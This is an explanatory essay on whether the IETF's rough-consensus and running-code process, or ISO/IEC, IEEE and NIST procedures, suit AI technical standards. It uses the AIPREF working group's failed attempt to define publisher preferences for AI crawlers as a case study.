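# IETF rough consensus and running code as a model for AI technical standards

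## How the IETF makes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the open body that writes the Internet's technical standards, including those for addressing computers, carrying web pages and delivering email. Its participants aim for "rough consensus" rather than voting. They reach it when they have considered and answered every objection, even if some objectors are still unhappy. They also look for "running code", meaning working implementations that show a specification is clear enough to build from and useful once built. People who want technical standards for AI could organise the work in the same way, or they could follow ISO and IEC, international organisations whose national members vote; IEEE, an engineers' association; or NIST, the US government's standards institute.

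A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common level of quality. A company that ignores a voluntary standard, such as one for email, breaks no law, but its mail server cannot exchange messages with anyone else's. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) describes the whole Internet as resting on "voluntary adherence to open protocols". The IETF can label a protocol "required" for Internet systems, as it does the Internet Protocol (IP), but the label only means that a system without it falls short of minimal conformance.

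The IETF has no formal membership, and people participate as individuals without formally representing their employers. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026) reports more than 100 working groups, each with a public mailing list and a charter that defines its task. The groups fall into seven areas under area directors, whom a nominating committee selects. The area directors and the IETF chair form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. The July 2026 meeting had 1,902 registrations, about a third of them remote, and 22% of the participants were attending for the first time (IETF, 2026).

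### Clark's slide of 1992

The motto about rough consensus came out of a dispute. By the early 1990s the Internet was growing fast enough to threaten a shortage of IP addresses, and the tables that routers use to direct traffic were getting larger. In June 1992 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a small senior committee that then had final authority over standards, proposed to build the next version of IP on part of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). This was ISO's rival suite of network standards, and its equivalent of IP already had longer addresses. Many IETF participants disliked the choice, and disliked even more that a committee had bypassed them to make it.

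The IETF met a month later, and David Clark of MIT addressed the full meeting. His slides, titled *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992), address the dispute only indirectly. Most of them concern security, video and the telephone companies' network plans. OSI appears near the end as "the standards elephant of yesterday", with a warning that today's elephant is "right here", in the IETF. Clark then asked how a growing community should manage change and listed conflicting answers: an open process to let all voices be heard, a closed one to make progress, a quick one to keep up with reality, and a slow one to leave time to think. He did not say how to reconcile them. The famous lines come directly below the list: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting", and then "We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

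Clark's "kings" were probably the IAB, given the timing. Two slides later he compared the IAB's power of consent over the IESG's proposals to that of the House of Lords. Within two years the IETF had moved final approval of standards from the IAB to the IESG. It later designed its own successor to IPv4, called IPv6, without using the OSI protocol, but the tensions on Clark's slide remained.

### The path of a document

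The IETF publishes its standards and other documents in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Three RFCs set the current procedure. RFC 2026 (1996) defines the standards process, RFC 2418 (1998) governs working groups, and RFC 6410 (2011) reduced the levels of standard from three to two.

Replacements were being written but were unfinished by the autumn of 2026. Salz and colleagues date the start of the rewriting to August 2024. In July 2026 the status page for the responsible IETF group, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* (2026), listed both replacement texts as drafts. In *2026bis update*, Salz and Bradner (2026) still planned another version and another round of comment for the successor to RFC 2026, and the group's mailing list at the IETF (2026) showed no approval of either text by mid-September. The group is supposed to record current policy without adding to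 it, so its drafts are a fair guide to the rules in force.

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post. It has no standing as a standard and expires after six months unless it is updated. If no existing working group covers the subject, the proposer can ask an area director for a "Birds of a Feather" (BoF) session to test whether there is enough interest to pursue it. The IESG then decides whether to charter a working group. Its criteria include whether the interest extends beyond a single vendor and whether the IETF is in a position to affect the technology.

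Next the working group may adopt the draft. Adoption makes the text the basis for the group's work and transfers control of changes from the original author to the group. It does not mean the group agrees with the contents, and the group can drop the draft later. Most of the argument happens on the mailing list. When people at a meeting decide something that has not been discussed on the list, they have to bring it back to the list, which protects participants who cannot travel.

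Once the text seems ready, the working group's chair usually issues a working group last call, a final request for objections that normally runs for two weeks. If the chair finds rough consensus, the draft goes to the area director and the IESG. The IESG then issues a last call to the whole IETF, which lasts at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group. Anyone may comment. The IESG can then approve the document, approve it with a different label, suggest changes, or reject it with detailed reasons. The draft successor to RFC 2026 did not state who judges whether the wider IETF has reached consensus. According to July 2026 minutes (IETF, 2026), participants agreed that everyone understands the IESG to be the judge, and that they should write this down.

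The approved text goes to the RFC Editor for publication. Anyone, whether or not they took part in the working group, can complain about its decision on either of two grounds: that the group did not adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the result. The complaint goes first to the chair, then, if unresolved, to the area director, the IESG and finally the IAB. Appeals must start within two months of the decision becoming public. The IAB can annul an IESG decision but cannot substitute its own. Someone who thinks the procedures themselves are unfair can go to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation.

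### Which RFCs are standards, and where code counts

An RFC number shows only that a document is in the series. The label that the IESG assigns determines its status.

| Label | What it marks | Working code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed Standard | A stable, reviewed specification with, normally, no known technical gaps | Usually optional, though the IESG may demand it |
| Internet Standard | A mature specification in successful use | At least two independent implementations that work together |
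| Best Current Practice | The community's view of how to do something, including how to run the IETF | No requirement |
| Experimental | A product of research or development | No requirement |
| Informational | General information for the community | No requirement |
| Historic | A specification that is obsolete or has a successor | No requirement |

Only the first two labels belong to the standards track. A specification must spend at least six months as a Proposed Standard before it can become an Internet Standard. It must also meet four conditions, which Salz and Bradner carry over from RFC 6410. It must have at least two independent implementations that interoperate, with widespread deployment and successful operation. Its text must have no known errors that would prevent a new implementation from working with existing ones. It must not contain unused features that greatly increase its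 complexity. If implementers need a patent licence, at least two of them must have obtained one separately.

The formal requirement for running code applies to Internet Standards, the upper level, which many important specifications never reach. HTTP/2, which a large share of web traffic uses, is a Proposed Standard, the lower level. Running code is customary at that level and counts strongly in a specification's favor, but the IESG normally requires it only when a specification could seriously affect core protocols or the Internet's operation.

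Participants have long known that the motto overstates the IETF's reliance on running code. Crocker (2013), reviewing a draft on consensus by Pete Resnick, wrote that the IETF prefers and values experience but is "perfectly capable" of deciding without any. Crocker's example was SPF, a widely used check against forged email senders. Some participants argued that the IETF must not standardise the way SPF stores its data, despite its popularity, because the design misused the Internet's naming system. Crocker disagreed with them, but their position shows that deployed products do not automatically take precedence over theory. Resnick (2013) did not really dispute the point, replying that the draft stated the IETF's credo and that the IETF does not always live up to it.

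### Reasons over numbers: RFC 7282

That draft became RFC 7282, the fullest account of what rough consensus is supposed to mean. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) begins with a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with data format A. Several people object. The chair tries format B, even more people object, and the chair concludes that the group is stuck. The chair should have asked whether anyone *cannot live with* format A, and why, instead of looking for agreement. The answers separate people who would merely have preferred something else from people who think A will not work. There is also no consensus if nobody objects to a proposal because nobody cares about it.

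The group must answer an objection that survives this questioning, but it does not have to give way. Resnick imagines an objector who calls protocol X a hack and wants the simpler protocol Y. Others agree that Y is more elegant, but reply that they already have a lot of code resembling X and that an untested design could break interoperability. Even if the objector is not persuaded, the chair can declare rough consensus, because the group understood the complaint and gave a reason for accepting the drawback. The chair cannot rely on many people saying that the objection is invalid, since that "would simply be to take a vote."

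Resnick also excludes two ways of making an objection go away. One is capitulation, when tired objectors stop arguing about a problem they still think is real. The other is horse-trading, when two sides each drop a valid objection so that both of their proposals get in, which leaves the document with two unsolved problems. Crocker thought it unrealistic to exclude horse-trading, because people trade minor preferences all the time and this speeds up the work. Resnick replied that it is fine to accept semicolons when you prefer commas, as long as you can live with semicolons, but not to accept something you think is wrong to win support on another point. This rule is demanding for a group whose members have conflicting interests, because negotiators normally settle such conflicts by trading concessions.

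At meetings a chair may ask supporters of each option to hum instead of raising their hands. For Resnick, the hum helps the chair decide where to start the discussion. If option A gets more support, the chair can ask the people who dislike A to explain what is wrong with it. A few loud hums for A and many lukewarm ones for B may also mean that some people see serious problems with B, which makes A the easier place to start. When a hum splits evenly, groups have tossed a coin to choose which proposal to discuss first, though a fatal flaw would still rule out the chosen proposal. A show of hands can serve the same purpose, but it tempts people to count. Crocker doubted that real meetings work this way, saying that chairs nearly always call for a hum to find out whether one option has a strongly dominant following.

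In the first of Resnick's two hardest cases, a working group has over 100 active participants, and nearly all of them want to publish a protocol. A few warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to back off when traffic builds up. Nobody replies. At last call, 100 people write that the document is ready, but there is no rough consensus because the objection is still unanswered. If the group had discussed the congestion problem and found good reason to go ahead anyway, it could have had rough consensus with the same numbers. In Resnick's words, a group can proceed with issues it has "purposely dismissed, but not ones that have been ignored".

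The second case reverses the numbers. Half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group. One of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with an elegant new one that runs especially well on that person's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm is widely implemented and works acceptably even on that hardware, and that a new one carries risk. The chair finds rough consensus and issues a last call. The objector then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages in favour of the new algorithm. The chair asks each for new information and gets none. Five people are now for the document and about 100 against it, and the chair may still declare rough consensus. Resnick applies the same test even when the newcomers are knowledgeable developers, but admits that the decision is then harder and that an appeal would be "incredibly difficult"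 to sort out.

This protects the process against anyone who can mobilise a crowd, which is an advantage for a body that cannot define who its voters would be. But it gives a lot of discretion to the chair, whom participants do not elect and the area director can remove at will. Crocker called the arrangement fragile, because one person can easily misjudge an objection. Resnick answered that the group can argue that it has dealt with an objection, but somebody has to make the final decision, and appeals exist for when the chair gets it wrong. It also helps that both cases involve claims engineers can check, such as whether the protocol backs off under congestion. A chair has much less evidence to use when the objection is about who should bear a burden.

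### How much of this the IETF practises

Resnick's RFC 7282 is not binding. The IESG's *Document Action* (2014) approved it as Informational and noted that no working group had produced it, and Resnick wrote that it changes no procedure. The binding text is RFC 2418, under which the working group's dominant view generally prevails. Dominance means a general sense of agreement, regardless of volume or persistence, but RFC 2418 adds that 51% of the working group is too little for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough. Resnick quotes this passage and disagrees with it.

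Crocker, who had co-written the 1994 version of those guidelines, mainly objected in the review that Resnick had confused what the IETF did with what it ought to do. Crocker recalled that in the 1990s people talked about needing a strongly dominant majority and hardly ever about a special role for the minority. Resnick called the criticism fair and promised to separate practice from theory, but also reported that veterans who at first denied ever having meant such a thing usually changed their minds when they considered the extreme cases. The published version reflects some of the criticism. It presents its view as a change from how the IETF had sometimes described rough consensus, and it calls the process "ideally suited" to guarding against recruited crowds, rather than "designed" to do so, as the draft had claimed.

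IESG members also had mixed opinions of the draft. In the ballot record of the IETF (2014), area director Adrian Farrel found it ironic that a document about consensus had debatable consensus behind it, "because it is basically Pete's views", but he did not block it. Ted Lemon, another area director, had already found the draft useful on several occasions.

Crocker seems to have the better case on the history, since the 1994 guidelines even allowed balloting to determine consensus. He and Resnick mostly agreed about what was happening by 2013. Resnick wrote because, in his words, "more and more of our actions are now indistinguishable from voting", with chairs calling for a hum and announcing the louder side as the winner.

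The current rewrite moves partway towards Resnick's position. In their March 2026 draft, Salz and colleagues replaced the sentence about 51% and 99% with a pointer to RFC 7282. By July they had removed the pointer, perhaps because an Informational document is awkward to cite in a text meant to record policy. At the July meeting, Colin Perkins argued that the percentages are wrong because even a 99% majority cannot override a valid, unresolved technical objection. Others complained that "rules lawyers" exploit the sentence, and the group agreed to leave it out.

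The August version by Salz (2026) and the same co-editors keeps the rest of the old language, including the rule that the dominant view generally prevails. Under another retained passage, if 100 people attended a meeting and only a few people on the mailing list disagree with its decision, the chair should treat the consensus as confirmed. The passage also calls for time to consider any objections, but it is still hard to reconcile with Resnick's first case, in which a few people with unanswered objections can block a hundred. A group that adopted "rough consensus" for AI standards would have to decide which of the two meanings it intended.

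## The case for the IETF's way and the case for ISO, IEEE and NIST

Three other organisations already write standards or guidance for AI. SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, and its members are national standards bodies. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) is the standards arm of IEEE, an engineers' association. NIST is a US Department of Commerce agency that publishes measurement methods and guidance but does not regulate. The voting thresholds below come from the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the rulebook for both organisations' committees, and the IEEE SA operations manual.

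| | IETF | SC 42 | IEEE | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may take part | Anyone, as an individual | Experts whom a national body or a liaison organisation appoints | Anyone may attend meetings; voters in the final ballot pay a fee | Anyone may comment |
| Who decides | The chair, then the IESG, by judging rough consensus | National bodies: at least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | A balloting group: 75% must return a ballot, and 75% of the yes and no votes must be yes | NIST |
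| What is tested before publication | The text, and often working code, though code is usually optional | The text, through national comments | The text, through ballot comments | The text, through public comments |
| Is the text free? | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Why anyone complies | Products that ignore it cannot work with others | Customers want certificates, and laws can cite it | Customers or contracts ask for it | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it |
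| Example | HTTP/2, a web protocol | ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable management system | IEEE 7000, a design process | AI Risk Management Framework |

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible and how they assess risks. An outside auditor can certify the organisation, but the certificate does not show how well any particular model behaves. IEEE 7000 (2021) gives engineers a procedure for identifying the values of the people affected by a planned system and turning those values into design requirements. NIST's framework (2023) sorts risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and comes with no certificate.

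None of these is a protocol. Two companies can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without their products exchanging a message, so nobody could test the standard the IETF's usual way, by checking whether independent implementations work together.

### Consensus first, then a count

ISO and IEC hold votes, but they also rely on consensus, much as the IETF does. Their working groups operate by consensus, and the experts whom national bodies appoint act in a personal capacity. The committee chair judges whether a draft has consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

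Under Resnick's RFC 7282, one person with an unanswered technical objection can stop a document, whereas under the ISO/IEC rules the chair first asks whether the objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If it does not, the chair can record it and carry on.

The national bodies then vote on a near-final draft for 12 weeks. If that draft needs technical changes, they vote again on the final version, usually for six weeks. They can vote yes without giving reasons, but a no vote counts only if it comes with technical comments.

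A draft can meet one threshold and still fail the other. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 in favour and 10 against. The draft has its two-thirds majority but fails because a third of all votes are negative. If ten countries that took no part in the drafting also vote yes, the negatives fall to 10 out of 40 and the draft passes. ISO confirms in its guide to voting that the total includes such countries. By contrast, in Resnick's example of the recruited crowd, 100 newcomers without a new argument did not change the outcome. SC 42 also follows extra procedures for its parent committee, JTC 1, set out in a supplement to the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2023).

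IEEE also counts votes, but it controls who votes. No single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the balloting group. Participants who do not disclose their employers and other affiliations lose the right to vote. The working group must answer every comment and send unresolved objections, with its replies, to all the voters, who can then change their votes. Once approval reaches 75% and these rounds are over, the draft should go forward even if some objectors remain, because the manual gives IEEE "an obligation to the majority" to act without delay. Resnick would reject that reasoning, at least where a technical objection is still unanswered.

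### The case for the IETF's way

*Running code at IETF* (2021), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for Internet addresses, argues for the IETF's way by comparing it with ISO's failed OSI project. It is about networks, not AI. Its main complaint is that formal committees settled disagreements through compromise, "making everyone equally unhappy with the outcome". One telecommunications committee could not choose between data payloads of 32 and 64 bytes, so it settled on 48. Adding a five-byte header produced a 53-byte cell, a size nobody had wanted.

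The IETF, by contrast, wanted specifications that programmers could build from and get free of charge. It judged a proposal by whether it "makes sense to your peers", not by which company its author represented.

Free standards documents would probably help AI as much as they helped the Internet. A small open-source team could implement a protocol for AI agents without buying the specification, and security researchers could check it for flaws. Early implementations would show developers where a specification is ambiguous before many products depend on it.

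The claim about running code needs qualifying. In August 2021, APNIC found that only 122 of 4,832 standards-track RFCs, or 2.5%, had reached Internet Standard. The IETF's rivals can also learn from use. For a new technology, IEEE can issue a "trial-use" standard that lasts up to three years while users send in comments.

The IETF's independence from states is also part of its appeal. It has no national seats, so a government cannot instruct a delegation to block a document. But outsiders may still see such a body as national. According to APNIC's own history, many European supporters of OSI in the 1980s could not understand why anyone would commit to a technology that the United States controlled, and some critics called the Internet Protocol "DoD IP", after the US Department of Defense.

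### Who actually takes part

The IETF is open, but its participants are not a balanced group. According to IETF figures from its 2025 community survey, 53% of participants came from industry, 22% from academia, 9% from civil society and 8% from government. The community is much larger than the group that attends meetings. The mailing lists and attendance records contain about 50,000 email addresses, and 44% of participants have never taken part in a meeting. People at the July 2026 meeting reported coming from 77 countries or economies.

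Cost explains little of the imbalance, at least for remote participants. At the July meeting, 397 remote participants, 59% of the total, used a fee waiver. The survey identified other obstacles, such as the complexity of the process and the amount of reading newcomers face. Time is presumably another, since most charities, unlike companies, cannot pay an engineer to follow a mailing list for two years. The IETF lists the balance between "extensive corporate representation" and individual contribution as a continuing challenge.

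IEEE's one-third cap applies to categories such as producer and user. A company that sells AI systems and a company that buys them can fall into different categories, so the cap does not necessarily rule out a 53% industry share. Individual voters also classify themselves.

Even basic information is hard to get about JTC 21, Europe's counterpart of SC 42. It is the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are also national bodies. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission, which has seven officials registered as observers on the committee, replied that it "does not have access to or hold documents" showing the affiliations, and that it did not receive the agendas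 and minutes directly.

In July 2025, before that reply arrived, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations. It also said that no rule requires CEN and CENELEC to publish participants' names or minutes, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

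Official figures therefore don't show whether JTC 21 is more or less corporate than the IETF. The IETF is more transparent, because anyone can read the archived arguments on its mailing lists and see who made them.

### The case for national bodies and the law

Peter Cihon made an early case for the formal bodies in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon argued that international standards could spread good practice across borders, partly because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on them where they exist. Cihon urged AI labs and researchers to join the work that ISO/IEC and IEEE had already begun.

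National membership is supposed to make such standards legitimate. When a draft reaches the enquiry vote, each ISO member circulates it to interested parties at home and bases its vote on their comments. A hospital or a trade union can therefore influence the result without sending anyone to SC 42, and a government that later adopts the standard can point out that its own country had a vote. Nobody at the IETF can speak for a country. But the argument depends on how widely the national body consults. The Directives also let only registered experts join a working group, apart from guests who may attend two meetings.

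The legal advantage is clearest in the European Union. The AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from CEN and CENELEC, and JTC 21 drafts them. The Commission then checks whether each standard meets the law's requirements and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they comply with the parts of the law it covers. Companies can use another method, but then they have to show that it is good enough.

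Public authorities therefore have more say at the beginning and end of the process than in between. The Commission's observers attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not vote or draft. The Commission says it is "not empowered to interfere" in the technical substance if the procedure is lawful and the text matches the legislation. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

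This system has been slow to deliver for AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the technical board overseeing JTC 21 adopted two decisions to support the committee's work on the standards.

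In May 2026 EU legislators amended the Act, partly because the standards were missing. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. CEN and CENELEC published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, while the others were still in development. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after it is cited in the Official Journal.

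By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers developers of these models to a Code of Practice, which cannot give them the same presumption.

Formal procedure causes some of the delay. The ISO/IEC rules set aside at least 26 weeks for consultation and voting if a draft goes through all three rounds, not counting the time spent dealing with comments. The IETF's two last calls can take four weeks. But these minimums explain only a little of a delay measured in years, and the IETF's own survey describes the speed of its process as a persistent, unresolved concern. JTC 21 also had an unusually hard task, because it began work on the request before legislators had agreed the final text of the Act.

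### The case for a government convenor

According to NIST, people who want AI standards keep raising two needs that are hard to meet together: the standards must arrive quickly, and they must draw on expertise from many people who do not normally take part in standards work. NIST tries to meet both by writing a "zero draft", a thorough proposal, before a standards body takes up the subject. It chooses a topic after asking for suggestions, publishes an outline, collects comments and revises the text. It then submits the result to a standards body, which can change it.

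The strength of this approach is that someone is assigned to do the work. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz lists NIST's roles as research before standardisation, expertise during it, and help with adoption and tools afterwards. A volunteer committee may struggle to provide all of these. People can also influence a zero draft by email, without joining a committee or paying a fee.

The pilot covers public documentation of AI models and datasets, and a general framework for testing and evaluating AI systems. NIST released a full draft on documentation in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The testing document was still an outline. A convenor can move first, but NIST has not been especially fast. Its first full draft came about 16 months after the project's web page went online in March 2025, and a standards body would still have to go through its own process.

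NIST is also working on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST warned that without confidence in agents and ways for them to work together, innovators "may face a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The law firm Pillsbury noted that comment processes and listening sessions had deadlines in March and April.

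*NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), published by ANSI, which represents the United States in ISO, lists three lines of work: industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies; open-source protocols that a community develops and maintains; and research on agent security and identity. The support for open-source protocols is close to the IETF's way of working. The aim of US leadership is harder to reconcile with being a neutral convenor, and it gives other governments a reason to treat NIST's drafts as American proposals, however good the engineering is.

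### Where the views part

People who favour one of these approaches can accept much of the others. NIST wants standards bodies to take over its drafts, and the organisations often work on different problems. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium than one might expect, and described the IETF's AI groups as working on "fairly specific problems". But two disagreements would remain even if the organisations divided the work sensibly.

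One question is whether open consensus works when participants' interests conflict. For example, a developer may understand every argument for a rule on how much training data developers must disclose, and still refuse to agree because disclosure is expensive or exposes the company to lawsuits. An IETF chair would have to decide whether those reasons are good enough, without any measurement that could settle the matter. A vote at ISO or IEEE at least ends the dispute. Supporters of the IETF can answer that a vote shows only which side is larger, and that requiring reasons protects a small participant with a good argument from a well-organised bloc.

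The other disagreement is over whether voluntary standards can work for safety norms, meaning rules about what an AI system or its developer must do to limit harm. APNIC holds that the usefulness of a standard is "ultimately a decision of the market, not the IETF". Leaving that decision to the market works well for interoperability, because customers want products that work together. But the people harmed by an unsafe AI system are often not its customers, so a developer who ignores a safety standard may not lose sales.

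The EU puts the duty in law and uses standards to explain how to meet it. An RFC cannot fill that role directly, because only three European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, can produce harmonised standards. However, legal backing did not secure OSI's adoption. Many governments committed their agencies to buying OSI products, yet APNIC recalls vendors helping those agencies write excuses for choosing Internet protocols instead. The agencies could see which network worked, but the buyer of an AI system usually cannot easily tell whether it is safe.

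## What happened when the IETF took up AI

AI companies collect text and images from the web to build their products, and many publishers want to limit this or be paid for it. In January 2025 the IETF chartered a working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) to give publishers a standard way to state what they allow. In July 2026 several hundred people joined a session in Vienna on a second project, protocols for AI agents. AIPREF is the better test of whether open consensus can resolve conflicting interests, because its participants want incompatible things. In the agent work, most participants wanted the products to work together and argued about what, if anything, the IETF should add.

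### How AIPREF lost its agreement

Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to avoid. The file lists crawlers by name and has no standard way to distinguish between uses of a page. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but doesn't want its articles used to train chatbots has to find out what each company's crawlers are for and list the crawlers one by one. AIPREF was meant to make this easier, as its chairs Nottingham and Krishnan explained in *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025).

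The group planned two documents, one defining a vocabulary of preferences and the other specifying how to attach them to content. Both were due at the IESG by 31 August 2025, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

At first the schedule looked realistic. In July 2025 the group wanted something "good enough to be shipped quickly", according to minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences*. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) also said that agreement was emerging. Open Future is an insider, since its Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary and the text grew out of its proposal. It reported that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus after a two-day design meeting in July. The main trouble was a proposed category for AI use, meaning what a finished model does with content, as opposed to training. Participants held two positions on it that they could not reconcile.

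The chairs issued a working group last call (WGLC) anyway, on the version that Keller and Thomson (2025) published as *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* on 5 September. The call closed on 18 September. Five days later the area director moved both deadlines to August 2026. The chairs opened the next meeting, in Zürich, with slides that read "WGLC has failed".

The IETF's slides *AI Preferences Zürich* (2025) explain that many people had joined since an earlier meeting in Brussels, where the work had seemed on track. The chairs wrote that the strength of the disagreements "was not apparent then", so the newcomers seem to have mostly exposed an existing conflict. Early agreement in an open group may not last, because it includes only the people who have joined so far.

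The chairs also thought the group could still reach consensus on a preference about AI training once it had settled some definitions and an exception for search. They saw little consensus on AI use or on a single category covering everything. They asked whether the charter was still achievable, and whether the group could deliver just the training preference.

The group instead tried to rebuild the vocabulary. According to Open Future, discussion in Zürich shifted from categories based on a system's inputs to categories based on its outputs. In November 2025 the chairs told the wider IETF that it was "currently unforeseeable" whether they would meet the new deadline. By March 2026 they had removed many of the contentious terms. Nottingham told that month's IETF (2026) meeting that the group made progress at its interim meetings but little between them.

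The working group struggled even with the easier part. At an interim meeting in March, participants argued over whether "AI training" should include fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a general model to a narrower job, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026). In April, they were still reviewing basic use cases at a meeting in Toronto. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record two participants asking for more granular signals, particularly for private agreements that override a general preference.

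The group scheduled another interim meeting for 26 August 2026, and version 08 of the vocabulary followed in September. It was still the latest version on 28 November, after the IETF's autumn meeting, so the group had missed its second deadline too. Version 08 carries a notice near the top that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS of the Working Group either in whole or ...". The IETF listed the companion draft on attaching preferences as expired in mid-2026.

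### What the draft would let a publisher say

In version 08, Keller and Thomson (2026) define three categories. A publisher can allow or disallow each one, or leave it unstated.

| Category | Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Training | train-ai | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model | Training models that only do non-generative tasks |
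| AI Use | ai-use | Giving content to a generative model as input | Content that the user provides directly |
| Search | search | Selecting content and directing users to it, with a link | Generating summaries |

The draft gives the example "train-ai=y, search=n", which allows training, disallows search and leaves AI use "unknown". Most newspapers would probably prefer roughly the opposite, "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y", which would permit ordinary search results but not a chatbot's summary of the article. The Search category overrides the other two, so allowing search also lets a search company train models on the content, as long as it uses them only for that kind of search.

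A crawler may find more than one statement about the same content. If any of them disallows a use, the result is "disallowed", unless the crawler has another way to resolve the conflict. This rule protects a photographer whose pictures appear on a permissive website. But a blogger who welcomes AI training can be overruled by a hosting company that forbids it, and the crawler may be unable to tell which of them made which statement. A contract can override these statements, which partly meets what the participants in Toronto wanted.

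Keller and Thomson write that the specification does not "ensure that preferences are followed", and that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences". They also take no position on how a crawler should treat an "unknown". A site that wants to enforce its preferences needs other tools, starting with a way to identify its visitors. Another IETF working group, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for bots to prove their identity cryptographically, so that a crawler cannot impersonate one from a trusted company. This would help a site block crawlers that violate its preferences, but it would not define what counts as a violation.

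The law is probably why people fought so hard over a signal that anyone may ignore. Keller and Thomson intend the vocabulary partly for places where stating a preference creates legal obligations, and EU copyright law lets rightsholders opt out of much commercial text and data mining by machine-readable means. There, the definition of "AI training" could determine what a publisher has forbidden. Under one section still in dispute, respecting training preferences would include passing them on with the finished model, for instance by listing the full range of preferences attached to its training data. A developer that trained on billions of pages would have to keep extensive records to do this.

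The debate also left out the people who use AI systems. *AI Preferences Signaling: End User Impact*, an Internet-Draft that the IETF lists among the group's related documents, made this criticism in November 2025. Suppose a reader with poor eyesight gives an assistant a link to a long article and asks for a summary. Under version 08, the publisher's objection to AI use does not apply if a link counts as content "directly provided by the user". If it doesn't count, the assistant would have to refuse the request in order to respect the publisher's wishes. The group had not decided whether a link counts. AI companies have a commercial reason to argue the reader's side of this question, but they can't be relied on to represent readers in general.

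### Did the process fail?

The IETF's AIPREF working group had 20 months to produce a short list of labels, but it missed two deadlines and had no agreed text at the end, even though it had already left out the hardest questions, such as whether anyone must obey the labels. AI companies kept collecting content during the discussions, so anyone who preferred the existing situation could gain by continuing to object. Some publishers may also have preferred no standard to a weak one, since they could still block crawlers or negotiate licences.

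On the opposite reading, the IETF did what it promises to do. Its chairs had a text, a deadline and some early momentum, and could have dismissed the newcomers for arriving late. Instead, they announced that the last call had failed. By Resnick's test, the newcomers' unanswered objections mattered regardless of how many people raised them. Falsely declaring consensus would also have achieved little, because a voluntary signal works only if the companies that run crawlers choose to read it. Those companies could also have ignored the result of a vote they lost at ISO or IEEE.

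The second reading is right about the chairs' decision in September 2025, but their refusal to declare an agreement does not support the larger claim that open consensus can settle such conflicts. In Zürich the chairs had suggested publishing the training preference first, since agreement on it was closest. The group does not seem to have done this, and a year later publishers still did not have that preference. One possible reason is that people who cared most about AI use feared losing their leverage once the training label was finished. Even under Resnick's ban on horse-trading, participants can see that the parts are connected.

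### MCP, A2A and the Vienna poll

By the time AI agents reached the IETF, companies had already written and shipped protocols for them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. Both companies gave their protocols that year to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, counts them among "the protocols at the heart of agentic AI".

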